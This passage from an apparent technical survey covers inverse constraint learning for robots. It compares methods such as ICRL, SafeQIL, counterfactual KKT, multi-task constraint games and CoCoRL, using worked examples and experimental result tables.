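The researchers illustrated the calculation with two robot arms pulling a rope past an obstacle. They added position errors of up to 5 millimetres to the keypoints and to the obstacle's centre, which gives $r=0.01$ metres. The learned clearance changed only slightly, from 38.2 to 38.0 centimetres. The bound is more cautious and raised the required clearance to 39.3 centimetres when it included both kinds of error.

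The rope's exact dynamics are unknown, so Qiu and colleagues chose illustrative values for $\kappa$, $\epsilon_f$ and $\bar\nu$, and the resulting margin of just over 1 centimetre is not a proven safe distance. It is also smaller than the errors of about 3 centimetres in the clearances that KCL learned for the rope task.

When the researchers randomly removed half of the tracked observations from a video of a real wheeled robot and filled the gaps by interpolation, the learned clearance changed by less than 1 centimetre. With 50 keypoints and 50 object centres, the learning program took about two seconds to solve.

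Qiu and colleagues then compared KCL with other methods that use keypoints. The table gives success rates in simulation over 1,000 trials for an arm carrying a cup past an obstacle and 100 trials for the rope.

| Task and method | Kept the learned clearance | Avoided the obstacle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup: KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cup: imitation of the keypoints' movement | 63.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
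| Cup: constraints proposed by a vision-language model | 64.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Cup: learned cost without constraints | 0.3% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Rope: KCL | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Rope: constraints proposed by a vision-language model | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Rope: learned cost without constraints | 38% | 82% | 0% |

For the cup, two of the alternatives avoided the obstacle nearly as often as KCL but often came closer to it than the expert had. The rope was harder because the network cannot predict exactly how it will bend. KCL broke the learned clearance in 5 per cent of the 100 rope trials but failed to avoid the obstacle in 8 per cent. So in at least three trials the rope kept the learned clearance and was still unsafe, which means the learned boundary must have been too close to the obstacle.

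On real machines, KCL satisfied its constraints and reached the goal in all five trials with the wheeled robot, all five with the arm and cup, and all six with the rope. A method that avoided the obstacle 92 per cent of the time would succeed in all six rope trials about 61 per cent of the time, so the real trials do not show that KCL is safer on real machines than in simulation.

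## What do reinforcement-learning methods recover?

The KKT methods need a formula or a trained model for the machine's dynamics, and most also need an assumed shape for the constraint. Most reinforcement-learning methods need neither, because they train a policy in a simulator and compare its behaviour with the expert's. They search for a constraint that makes the demonstrations probable. Most return a score for each state and action, so a designer who wants a hard constraint still has to turn that score into a boundary.

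### The most probable constraint

Scobee and Sastry assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks trajectories with a high reward. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the unsafe set, which here may contain actions as well as states. If the dynamics are deterministic, a trajectory $\xi$ that avoids $\mathcal{A}$ and has total reward $R(\xi)$ has the probability

$$
P(\xi\mid\mathcal{A})=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(\mathcal{A})},\qquad
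Z(\mathcal{A})=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{avoiding}\ \mathcal{A}}e^{R(\xi')}.
$$

A trajectory that enters $\mathcal{A}$ has probability zero. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from $Z$, which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

Suppose a delivery robot has five routes to a desk and loses 1 point of reward for every 10 metres it travels. The operator always takes the corridor.

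| Route | Length | Probability if nothing is forbidden | Kitchen forbidden | Kitchen and lab forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 m | 53.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, then store room | 20 m | 19.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Lab | 20 m | 19.6% | 72.1% | 0 |
| Corridor | 30 m | 7.2% | 26.5% | 95.3% |
| Yard | 60 m | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.7% |

Forbidding the kitchen removes two routes and 72.8 per cent of the probability, compared with 19.6 per cent for the lab or the store room and 0.4 per cent for the yard. The algorithm is greedy, so it forbids the kitchen first, then recalculates the probabilities and forbids the lab.

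The candidates are single states, actions or features of the environment. If the algorithm could forbid any set, it would forbid everything the expert had not done. The number of possible combinations doubles with every candidate, so the search has to be greedy. It may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two greedy choices remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would remove. Any number of greedy choices removes more than 63 per cent of what the best set of the same size would.

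To decide when to stop, the algorithm measures how far the predicted trajectories are from the demonstrated ones, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Since the operator always takes the corridor, the divergence here is minus the natural logarithm of the corridor's predicted probability. Forbidding the kitchen lowers it from 2.63 to 1.33, and forbidding the lab as well lowers it to 0.05. Forbidding the yard could lower it by only another 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the algorithm stops without forbidding the yard.

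The yard stays permitted even if it is full of holes, because the operator would rarely have gone that way anyway. The same problem occurred in a simulated 9 × 9 grid, where the goal was to the right of the start. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. No sensible route would have used that move even without the ban, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence that it was banned.

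The stopping rule also does not depend on the number of demonstrations. If only the kitchen were forbidden, an operator would take the corridor 26.5 per cent of the time, so a single trip along the corridor is weak evidence that the lab is also forbidden. Ten trips in a row would be much stronger evidence, since their probability would be about two in a million if only the kitchen were forbidden. The algorithm forbids the lab in both cases. In the grid experiment, a very low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations gave a close match to the observed trajectories, but a high share of the inferred constraints were false.

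Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot across and learned the reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, though the cells it marked were enough to make the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were free.

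Unlike the queries for guaranteed safe states, this method returns one constraint and does not show which others would fit. Its probability formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists later methods for random environments. Many of these methods use a related quantity called causal entropy.

### The ICRL loop

The greedy algorithm has to consider every state and action separately, which is impossible when they are continuous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network $\zeta(x,u)$ that gives each state and action a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta(\xi)$, is the product of the scores of its steps.

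Training alternates between a policy and the network. First, the algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current scores. It then samples trajectories $\hat\xi_1,\dots,\hat\xi_M$ from this policy and compares them with the expert's trajectories $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$. It changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\xi_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\hat\xi_j).
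$$

The first term raises the scores of what the expert did, and the second lowers the scores of what the policy did. If the expert and the policy behave alike, the terms cancel and the scores stop changing. Together, the two terms are the gradient of the same likelihood that Scobee and Sastry maximise. The second term comes from $Z$. The algorithm estimates the gradient of $Z$ from the policy's trajectories instead of summing over all possible ones.

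For the delivery robot, the first policy would mostly go through the kitchen, so the network would lower the kitchen's score. The next policy would mostly use the lab, and the network would lower that score too. The policy after that would take the corridor, as the operator does. An extra term in the objective rewards scores close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

The algorithm updates the network several times with the same trajectories, because training a new policy for every change to the network would take too long. It reweights the trajectories to allow for the changed scores and stops reusing them once the old and new policies would behave too differently. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, both the reweighting and the early stopping were important to the results.

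The researchers first tested the loop on a small track where a vehicle was supposed to drive clockwise and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile. A policy trained only on the reward drove back and forth over one tile and earned more than the expert. With the learned constraint, the policy drove around the track. They also trained HalfCheetah (18 state variables) and a four-legged robot (113 state variables) not to go more than 3 units behind the origin. The policies reached the expert's level on both.

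An imitation-learning method adapted to use the known reward did equally well on these tasks, while a plain classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones did much worse. So matching the expert on the training task is not enough to show that a method has found the right constraint.

### Where the constraint stops being hard

Malik and colleagues define their problem with hard constraints, but their algorithm solves a softer problem, partly because of how the network represents safety. The network's scores are always strictly between 0 and 1, so it never fully permits or forbids anything. A trajectory's score is the product of its step scores, so small deviations from 1 add up over a long trajectory. If every step of a 1,000-step trajectory scores 0.999, the trajectory scores only 0.37, even though each step looks safe.

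No policy can therefore bring the expected cost, $1-\zeta(\xi)$, to zero. Malik and colleagues set the limit on this cost to a very small positive number, which makes the constraint soft.

Training the policy weakens the constraint further. The algorithm uses a Lagrangian method, which enforces the constraint through a penalty, so the policy may violate even the soft limit until the penalty weight has settled.

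A designer can still get a hard constraint from the network by choosing a cut-off, such as 0.5, and having a planner reject every state and action that scores lower. But the constraint's boundary then depends on the cut-off, which the demonstrations may not determine.

### Could ordinary inverse reinforcement learning do the same?

The ICRL loop involves three nested problems: finding a cost, finding a weight for the cost, and finding a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that the weight is often unnecessary. Let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be the expected totals of reward and violation cost under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The full problem is

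$$
\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[R(\pi_E)-\lambda C(\pi_E)\big]-\big[R(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)\big],
$$

where $c$ is the cost function that determines $C$. The expression compares the expert's penalised reward with that of the best competing policy. It can be at most zero, because the competing policy may simply copy the expert. It reaches zero when no policy does better than the expert.

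Only the product $\lambda c$ matters here. A cost of 1 for entering the kitchen with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a weight of 1. If the family of possible costs contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, then $\lambda c$ is also in the family, so the search over $c$ already covers it and $\lambda$ can be fixed at 1. The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning for the reward $r-c$, with $r$ known and $c$ unknown.

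Hugessen and colleagues also prove that when the rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, and the set of policies meets a technical condition, any solution to the corresponding inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem. The theorem does not cover a network whose output must lie between 0 and 1, since a multiple of that output may be greater than 1. The main version of their method therefore sets no upper limit on the cost and uses a squared penalty to keep it small on the expert's data.

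They compared their method with an ICRL algorithm on five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Most of the constraints limited the robot's horizontal position. They measured the reward each policy earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with at least one violation. They summarised the results across the five robots in four ways, including the mean and the median.

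The basic version of their method had a significantly lower violation rate than the ICRL algorithm on three of the four summaries. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. Most of this improvement came from the squared penalty. The improved version also estimates future reward and future cost separately, and periodically resets part of the network to help it adapt as the learned cost changes.

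Hugessen and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah with demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. Both methods kept the violation rate near zero. Their own method earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only when 20 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. An earlier inverse reinforcement learning method earned no reward before its first violation at any level, so the choice of algorithm matters even when the problem is theoretically the same.

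The results varied widely between training runs, and each method had only five runs per robot. The two main methods also trained their policies with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues tried ICRL with the algorithm they used for their own method, ICRL performed poorly and they could not reproduce the published results. Some of their method's advantage may therefore come from the policy training, and they do not conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is always better.

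The theorem also does not mean that a planner can use penalties and constraints interchangeably. Hugessen and colleagues accept that a designer has to find a new penalty weight for each new task. The learned cost can show where the expert would not go, but its size is right only for the training task.

### SafeQIL

Some recent methods do not produce a constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that in the ICRL loop a single doubtful step can make an entire trajectory look unsafe, which can lead to overcautious policies, or a high reward can lead the policy through states whose safety is uncertain. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each step separately and changes how much future reward the policy expects from it.

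A *Q-value* is the expected total reward after a policy takes a given action in a given state. SafeQIL trains a second network to estimate the probability that a state came from the demonstrations. The task reward counts more in states that more closely resemble the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, the policy mostly receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability, which is −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01.

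SafeQIL also softly caps the Q-value in an unfamiliar state at the estimated value of the closest demonstrated state. Without this cap, a large expected reward could outweigh the penalty and lead the policy into unfamiliar states. The cap is only a penalty term in the training objective, so the Q-value can still exceed it.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person driving a small robot from the keyboard. In two tasks the robot only had to move around, and in the other two it also had to press buttons or push an object. They trained each method three times. The table shows the average reward and the average safety cost per episode. The safety cost is zero if the robot never breaks a constraint.

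| Task | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Variational ICRL: reward / cost | No constraint: reward / cost | Person: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

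Variational ICRL is a version of the loop that learns a probability distribution over constraints. It was safer than SafeQIL on two tasks and about as safe on a third, but it lost more reward when the robot had to handle objects. The original ICRL method had a higher cost than SafeQIL on every task, with either of two sets of training parameters.

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the unconstrained policy. None of the methods came close to the person, who broke no constraints and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The costs varied a lot between runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73.0, larger than the average.

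SafeQIL's second network estimates how familiar a state is. An unfamiliar state can still be safe, so SafeQIL does not give a planner an unsafe set to query.

### Generating unsafe examples from safe data

Early policies in the ICRL loop can break the constraint during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. *Offline* methods avoid this by learning only from recorded data. One of them, ICSDICE (2024), needs a second set of recordings, which may include violations and must be collected beforehand.

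Zhang and colleagues designed counterfactual KKT to learn a constraint of unknown shape from safe demonstrations alone. The method first trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the machine's next state. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's controls, and uses the network to predict where the changed controls would lead. If a changed sequence would get more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as an example of unsafe behaviour.

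This applies the argument from detours in Chou and colleagues' 2018 method to short stretches. A robot might gain reward over a short stretch by driving into a dead end, so the method adds an estimate, learned from the demonstrations, of the future reward from the last state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better-scoring sequence must include a violation if the expert is globally optimal and both the predicted motion and the estimated future reward are exact.

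None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the researchers checked the selected sequences against the true constraints of five simulated robots. For each robot, 92 to 100 per cent of the sequences contained a violation. For HalfCheetah, which must not go too far backwards, none of the sequences was unsafe after the first step, but 83 per cent were unsafe at the last step. Much shorter sequences would have missed most of these violations.

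A second part of the training applies the KKT conditions to the expert's steps. It penalises the network for marking demonstrated states as unsafe and for failing to explain the expert's choices. The full conditions link each step to its neighbours, but training with them was unstable, so the method uses a simplified version on each step separately.

An experiment with the five robots shows that both parts are necessary. Trained only on the generated sequences, the network was good at ranking states from safe to unsafe, but its cut-off rejected every state in the test data. Trained only on the KKT conditions, it accepted too many states for four of the five robots, and for most of them its ranking was close to random. With both parts, its ranking was nearly as good as with the generated sequences alone, and the share of states it accepted was on average 12 percentage points from the true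 share, compared with 53 points for the generated sequences alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

If the form of the constraint is known, the designer can use the fitted dynamics in a mixed-integer program instead. For HalfCheetah, one demonstration gave an estimated minimum position of −2.98, and the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, which is safe but forbids 0.95 units of permitted space.

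### Map errors and tracking errors

Zhang and colleagues then tested how useful the learned constraints were for planning in four simulated mazes, each with a differently shaped unsafe region. The average overlap between the learned and true regions was 0.707 for counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match.

To calculate the overlap, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as unsafe for every method and maze. The comparison therefore tests whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, but not whether it gets the size right. If the true region covered 10 per cent of the maze, even a perfect ranking would give an overlap of 0.67.

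For the planning test, a standard search algorithm found the shortest route that avoided the learned unsafe region, and a simple controller steered the robot from waypoint to waypoint. An "oracle" planner used the true map and the same controller, so any violation in the oracle runs must come from the robot straying from a correct route. The table shows the share of time steps the robot spent in the true unsafe region.

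| Maze | Overlap, counterfactual KKT | Violation with the true map | Violation with the counterfactual KKT map | Violation with the ICSDICE map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.590 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 0.724 | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0.815 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.698 | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

In the three mazes with rectangular obstacles, the controller sometimes cut corners even with the true map. Corner-cutting accounts for about two-thirds of the violation in the zigzag maze with the counterfactual KKT map. Over all four mazes, the average violation was 2.8 per cent with the true map and 7.5 per cent with the learned map, so map errors added about 4.8 percentage points. This split is approximate because changing the map also changes which corners the controller can cut.

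The disk maze had the best overlap but also the largest violation caused by map errors. The oracle never entered the disk, so the violation there is attributable to the map. It likely occurs because the shortest route runs along the edge of the mapped obstacle. If the map omits a thin strip of the disk, the robot will drive through that strip. Overlap can remain high despite this error because it weights every part of the region equally, even though a planner depends mostly on the edge.

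Safety margins around every mapped obstacle, like those in KCL, would protect against tracking errors and small map errors, but not against a large part of an obstacle missing from the map.

On the five simulated robots, the method also averaged 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE. The robots were still in violation for 3 to 74 of every 1,000 time steps. The researchers trained the final policies on additional recordings that could include violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. So although the method learned the constraint without unsafe data, this test does not show that it can train a whole policy without such data.

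These experiments all used a known reward, but Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing it with a neural network's estimate. For HalfCheetah, this raised the average number of violating steps from 54 to 134. When they trained the estimate to match the reward's slope as well as its value, the average fell to 51. The KKT conditions depend on the slope, so estimating the reward's value accurately is not enough.

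### Recorded behaviour outside robotics

When researchers generate the demonstrations themselves, they can compare the learned constraint with the true one. Scobee and Sastry could also do this in their experiment with walking volunteers, because they knew where the obstacle was. Researchers can't do this with recordings of ordinary driving, because they don't know the true constraint.

The gaps between cars reported in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* came from HighD, a set of highway recordings. The paper also includes a test on lane changes from a set called exiD. The soft-constraint algorithm stops training when its policy's behaviour differs little enough from the recorded drivers', as measured by a score. That score measures imitation, so it cannot separate a safety limit from the drivers' habitual caution.

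A hospital could not let an algorithm test treatments on patients to find out which are dangerous, so it would need an offline method, which learns from existing records. These records would be harder to interpret than driving data. A doctor may avoid a high dose because it is dangerous, because a lower one usually works, or because the patient has another illness that the records leave out. Higher survival among patients who received treatments the algorithm permits would not be enough to show that the prohibited ones are dangerous, since those patients may have been healthier to begin with. A clinician would have to check each learned prohibition against medical evidence before a planner enforced it.

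## Can a constraint learned from some tasks be reused in others?

A constraint can be reused in new tasks if the danger is the same in all of them and the demonstrations cover enough different tasks. For example, a kitchen robot has different goals and costs when it makes a sandwich and when it clears the table, but it must not break a plate during either task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for learning one constraint from many tasks, each with its own known reward. With such a constraint, a designer can add a new task by specifying only its goal and cost.

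### Why one task is weak evidence

Suppose an operator always drives a delivery robot along a corridor to the same desk, although the routes through the kitchen and the lab are shorter. This choice is explained equally well by a ban on the kitchen and the lab or by a ban on the whole building except the corridor. If the robot's next job is to fetch a parcel from the yard, the wider ban leaves it with no feasible plan.

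Some algorithms tend to learn the wider ban because of how they train policies. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the trained policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. Kim and colleagues point out that a learner that looks for differences between this policy and the expert can then improve its objective by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. A preference for small constraints reduces the problem but cannot show whether the yard is safe. A demonstration of another task can show that it is, because once an operator has driven through the yard to fetch a parcel, any constraint that forbids the yard contradicts the data.

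Experts with different preferences can also provide variety. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two experts on a small grid. One preferred walking on grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm sorted their unlabeled trajectories into groups, estimated each group's preferences, and forbade unvisited cells when doing so made the whole collection of trajectories clearly more probable.

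Over 50 sets of demonstrations, the algorithm found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden cells on average, but about 13 per cent of the cells it marked as forbidden were safe. These errors occurred in cells that neither expert had visited, and were more common when there were few demonstrations. Telling the experts apart made little difference to the learned constraint on this grid. When Shah and colleagues made the algorithm treat the experts as a single group, it still found 93.5 per cent of the forbidden cells, and about 14 per cent of the cells it marked were safe.

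### A game across many tasks

Kim and colleagues treat the multi-task problem as a game between a set of policies, one for each task, and a single constraint. Let $r^k$ be the reward for task $k$ and $\pi_E^k$ the expert's policy on it. $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of $c$ under policy $\pi$. The algorithm first discards any constraint whose expected total is above zero for some expert. It then repeats two steps:

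$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{for each task } k:\quad & \pi_i^k=\arg\max_\pi\ J(\pi,r^k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c_i)\le 0,\\
\text{for all tasks together:}\quad & c_{i+1}=\arg\max_c\ \sum_{j\le i}\sum_k\left[J(\pi_j^k,c)-J(\pi_E^k,c)\right]-R(c).
\end{aligned}
$$

For each task, the policy step finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The constraint step then looks for a constraint that gives high violation costs to the policies from this and earlier rounds, and low ones to the experts. The regularising term $R$ keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly.

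For the delivery robot, the method would penalize the kitchen and then the lab, as in the ICRL loop, but it would leave the yard open because the expert on the parcel job used it. Each round requires training a new policy for every task, so the method needs a lot of computation.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert. This policy may violate the true constraint more than the expert does, but only by an amount that approaches zero as the rounds continue. The theorem requires the true constraint to be in the assumed family, but it doesn't require an optimal expert. It doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is correct in places the policy never visits, and a new task may lead there.

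Recovering the true constraint everywhere requires far more evidence. The proof uses one optimal expert policy for every state-action pair, and the constraint must limit the reward each expert can get. None of the policies may be a mixture of the others. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves has 400 state-action pairs, so the designer would need 400 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

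They prove a weaker guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and as successful as the experts. One step of the proof shows how many tasks "enough" might mean. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidate constraints, and the learner keeps only those that permit every training expert. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each remaining candidate will permit the expert on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of future tasks if the number of training tasks satisfies

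$$
K\ge\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.
$$

With 1,000 candidates, 95 per cent confidence and $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives 530 tasks. That is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it allows serious violations on a rare task. The constraint is also soft in the formal version of the game. It limits an expected total and $c$ can be negative, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones.

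### What pooling the tasks achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the game in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. The experts demonstrated ten tasks with different goals, each from two starting points. After one round of the game, the learned policies matched the experts' reward and level of violation across the tasks. After more rounds, the learned constraint roughly reproduced the maze's walls.

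A constraint learned from only one of the ten tasks contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them, by averaging or by taking the strictest value at each point, did not work either. If only one expert used a passage, the other nine constraints may all forbid it, so it stays closed under both rules. In the joint game, that expert's visits count as evidence against a wall there for all ten tasks.

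The researchers trained and tested on the same ten goals, so the experiment is better evidence that pooled data can reveal the walls than that a robot will succeed on a new goal. The robot also relied on a planner to choose its route on a 10 × 10 grid, and on controllers trained in advance to move it in the four compass directions.

In two single-task tests, the game recovered the constraint almost exactly. Its error was 0.000 for a straight boundary and 0.006 for a speed limit, compared with 0.311 and 0.246 for an adaptation of the sampling method by Chou and colleagues. But the adaptation replaced both hit-and-run sampling and the integer program, because sampling whole trajectories was impractical for tasks with more than 1,000 steps. The comparison is therefore much more informative about long tasks with complicated dynamics than about the small planning problems the original method was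 designed for.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task game as a step towards learning control barrier functions, which help controllers keep a machine within a set of safe states.

### Why one penalty may not work for every task

Learning one penalty and adding it to the reward of every task does not always work. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples where this fails, each with one state and two actions.

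Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between aisles A and B on every trip, and neither aisle may take more than half of the trips on average. The only permitted policy is to choose each aisle with probability 0.5. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes this policy optimal. Any such reward must be equal for the two aisles, because otherwise always choosing the more rewarding aisle would be better. But equal rewards also make it optimal to always choose A, which breaks the limit on A, so every reward that makes the permitted policy optimal also makes an unsafe policy optimal.

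A shared penalty can fail even if the designer knows the rewards. Suppose both aisles earn 1 point on a morning job, while on an evening job A earns 0 and B earns 1. The expert must still divide the trips equally on both jobs. If $\hat c$ is a shared correction added to the rewards, it has to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{morning:}\quad & 1+\hat c(A)=1+\hat c(B),\\
\text{evening:}\quad & \hat c(A)=1+\hat c(B).
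\end{aligned}
$$

The morning job requires equal corrections, and the evening job requires A's correction to be 1 point higher. No correction can do both.

Kim and colleagues avoid this contradiction by giving each task its own multiplier. With a cost of 1 for using aisle B, a multiplier of 0 in the morning and 1 in the evening makes the two aisles equally rewarding in each job. The robot still has to obey the limit itself, because equal rewards alone would let it use the same aisle every time.

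*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes another way to resolve the tie. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under standard conditions, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with a modified reward if the objective includes a suitable regularising term, such as a bonus for random behaviour. With equal rewards, that bonus makes the even split the only optimal policy. They warn, however, that the modified reward, which depends on the task's multiplier, may not generalise to new dynamics or safety constraints. The bonus also does not resolve the contradiction between the morning and evening jobs.

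The counterexamples concern limits on how often something may happen, which are soft constraints. They do not rule out using the same penalty across tasks to enforce an absolute ban, since a large enough penalty can enforce the ban on a known set of tasks that the robot can complete safely. But demonstrations of old tasks do not show how much the robot might gain by violating the ban in a new task.

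### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

Lindner and colleagues propose Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which needs neither the experts' rewards nor a penalty weight. It describes each policy $\pi$ by its *feature expectations* $\mathbf f(\pi)$, a list of the expected discounted totals of chosen quantities, such as time spent close to another car. The method assumes that each limit has the form $\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)\le\xi_j$, where the weights $\phi_j$ and the threshold $\xi_j$ are unknown.

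Suppose one safe driver averages 4 seconds of hard braking per trip and never follows another car closely. Another never brakes hard but averages 4 seconds of close following. A new policy with 2 seconds of each is halfway between them. Whatever the unknown weights are, its cost is the average of two permitted costs, so it is also permitted. The same argument works for any number of demonstrated policies $\pi_i$ and any non-negative shares $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1:

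$$
\phi_j^\top\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)
=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi_i)
\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.
$$

The set of all these weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. A standard geometric algorithm finds linear inequalities that describe the hull, and each inequality becomes a constraint in a CMDP. An ordinary solver can then look for the policy with the highest reward on the new task.

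The proof requires every demonstrated policy to be safe and the unknown costs to be weighted sums of the chosen features, but the experts can be far from optimal. If one feature is the number of crashes and no demonstrated policy ever crashes, no policy in the hull does either, so the method enforces a hard constraint in that case.

In practice, a designer has to estimate the totals from a limited number of recordings. The guarantee then allows a small excess over the limits and holds only with high probability. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps only the points that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the totals. With too few recordings, there may be no such points.

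The hull can also exclude behaviour that looks obviously safe. For the two drivers above, the hull is the line between their totals, so it excludes a policy with 1 second of hard braking and 1 second of close following. A person would probably call that policy safer, but the assumptions do not rule out a constraint that requires the two totals to add up to at least 4 seconds. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits the demonstrations and forbids that policy. To permit policies outside the hull, a method must make further assumptions, for instance that less close following is never worse.

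If the experts are optimal, their choices can also reveal unsafe policies. Suppose one driver wants to go as fast as possible and averages 50 km/h, while another wants to go as slowly as possible and averages 30. If average speed is the only feature, every average between 30 and 50 is safe. An average of 60 must be unsafe, because the fast driver would have preferred it. Under these assumptions, averages below 30 are also unsafe, although in reality the slow driver may have had a goal other than going slowly. With several features, some policies remain undetermined, as they did in the queries about individual states.

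### Results with unknown rewards

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the machine could visit ten of the cells. Over 100 random trials, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and their reward approached the maximum possible for a safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers also tried three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the experts' rewards, but none learned safe policies.

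In a simulated driving test, the demonstrations showed cars turning left or right at an intersection, and the new task was to drive straight on. Every policy that the solver found inside the hull was safe. Sometimes it found none, particularly when the hull was small, and CoCoRL then used a default controller that waited in front of the intersection and earned no reward. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Its violations increased substantially on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward.

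Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay earlier behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the highest reward in the hull can always be reached at one of its corners, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. CoCoRL then cannot get a higher reward on the new task than the best demonstrated policy would. In the grid tests where the dynamics stayed the same, it did exactly as well as a baseline that picked the best demonstrated policy. The driving test partly answers the objection, because CoCoRL did much better than that baseline at driving straight on.

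The number of demonstrations is another difficulty. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough to make any loss of reward on a new task unlikely, assuming exactly optimal experts and linear rewards. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the formula gives about 15,200 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure too, but the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

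### Transferring a constraint or a corrected reward

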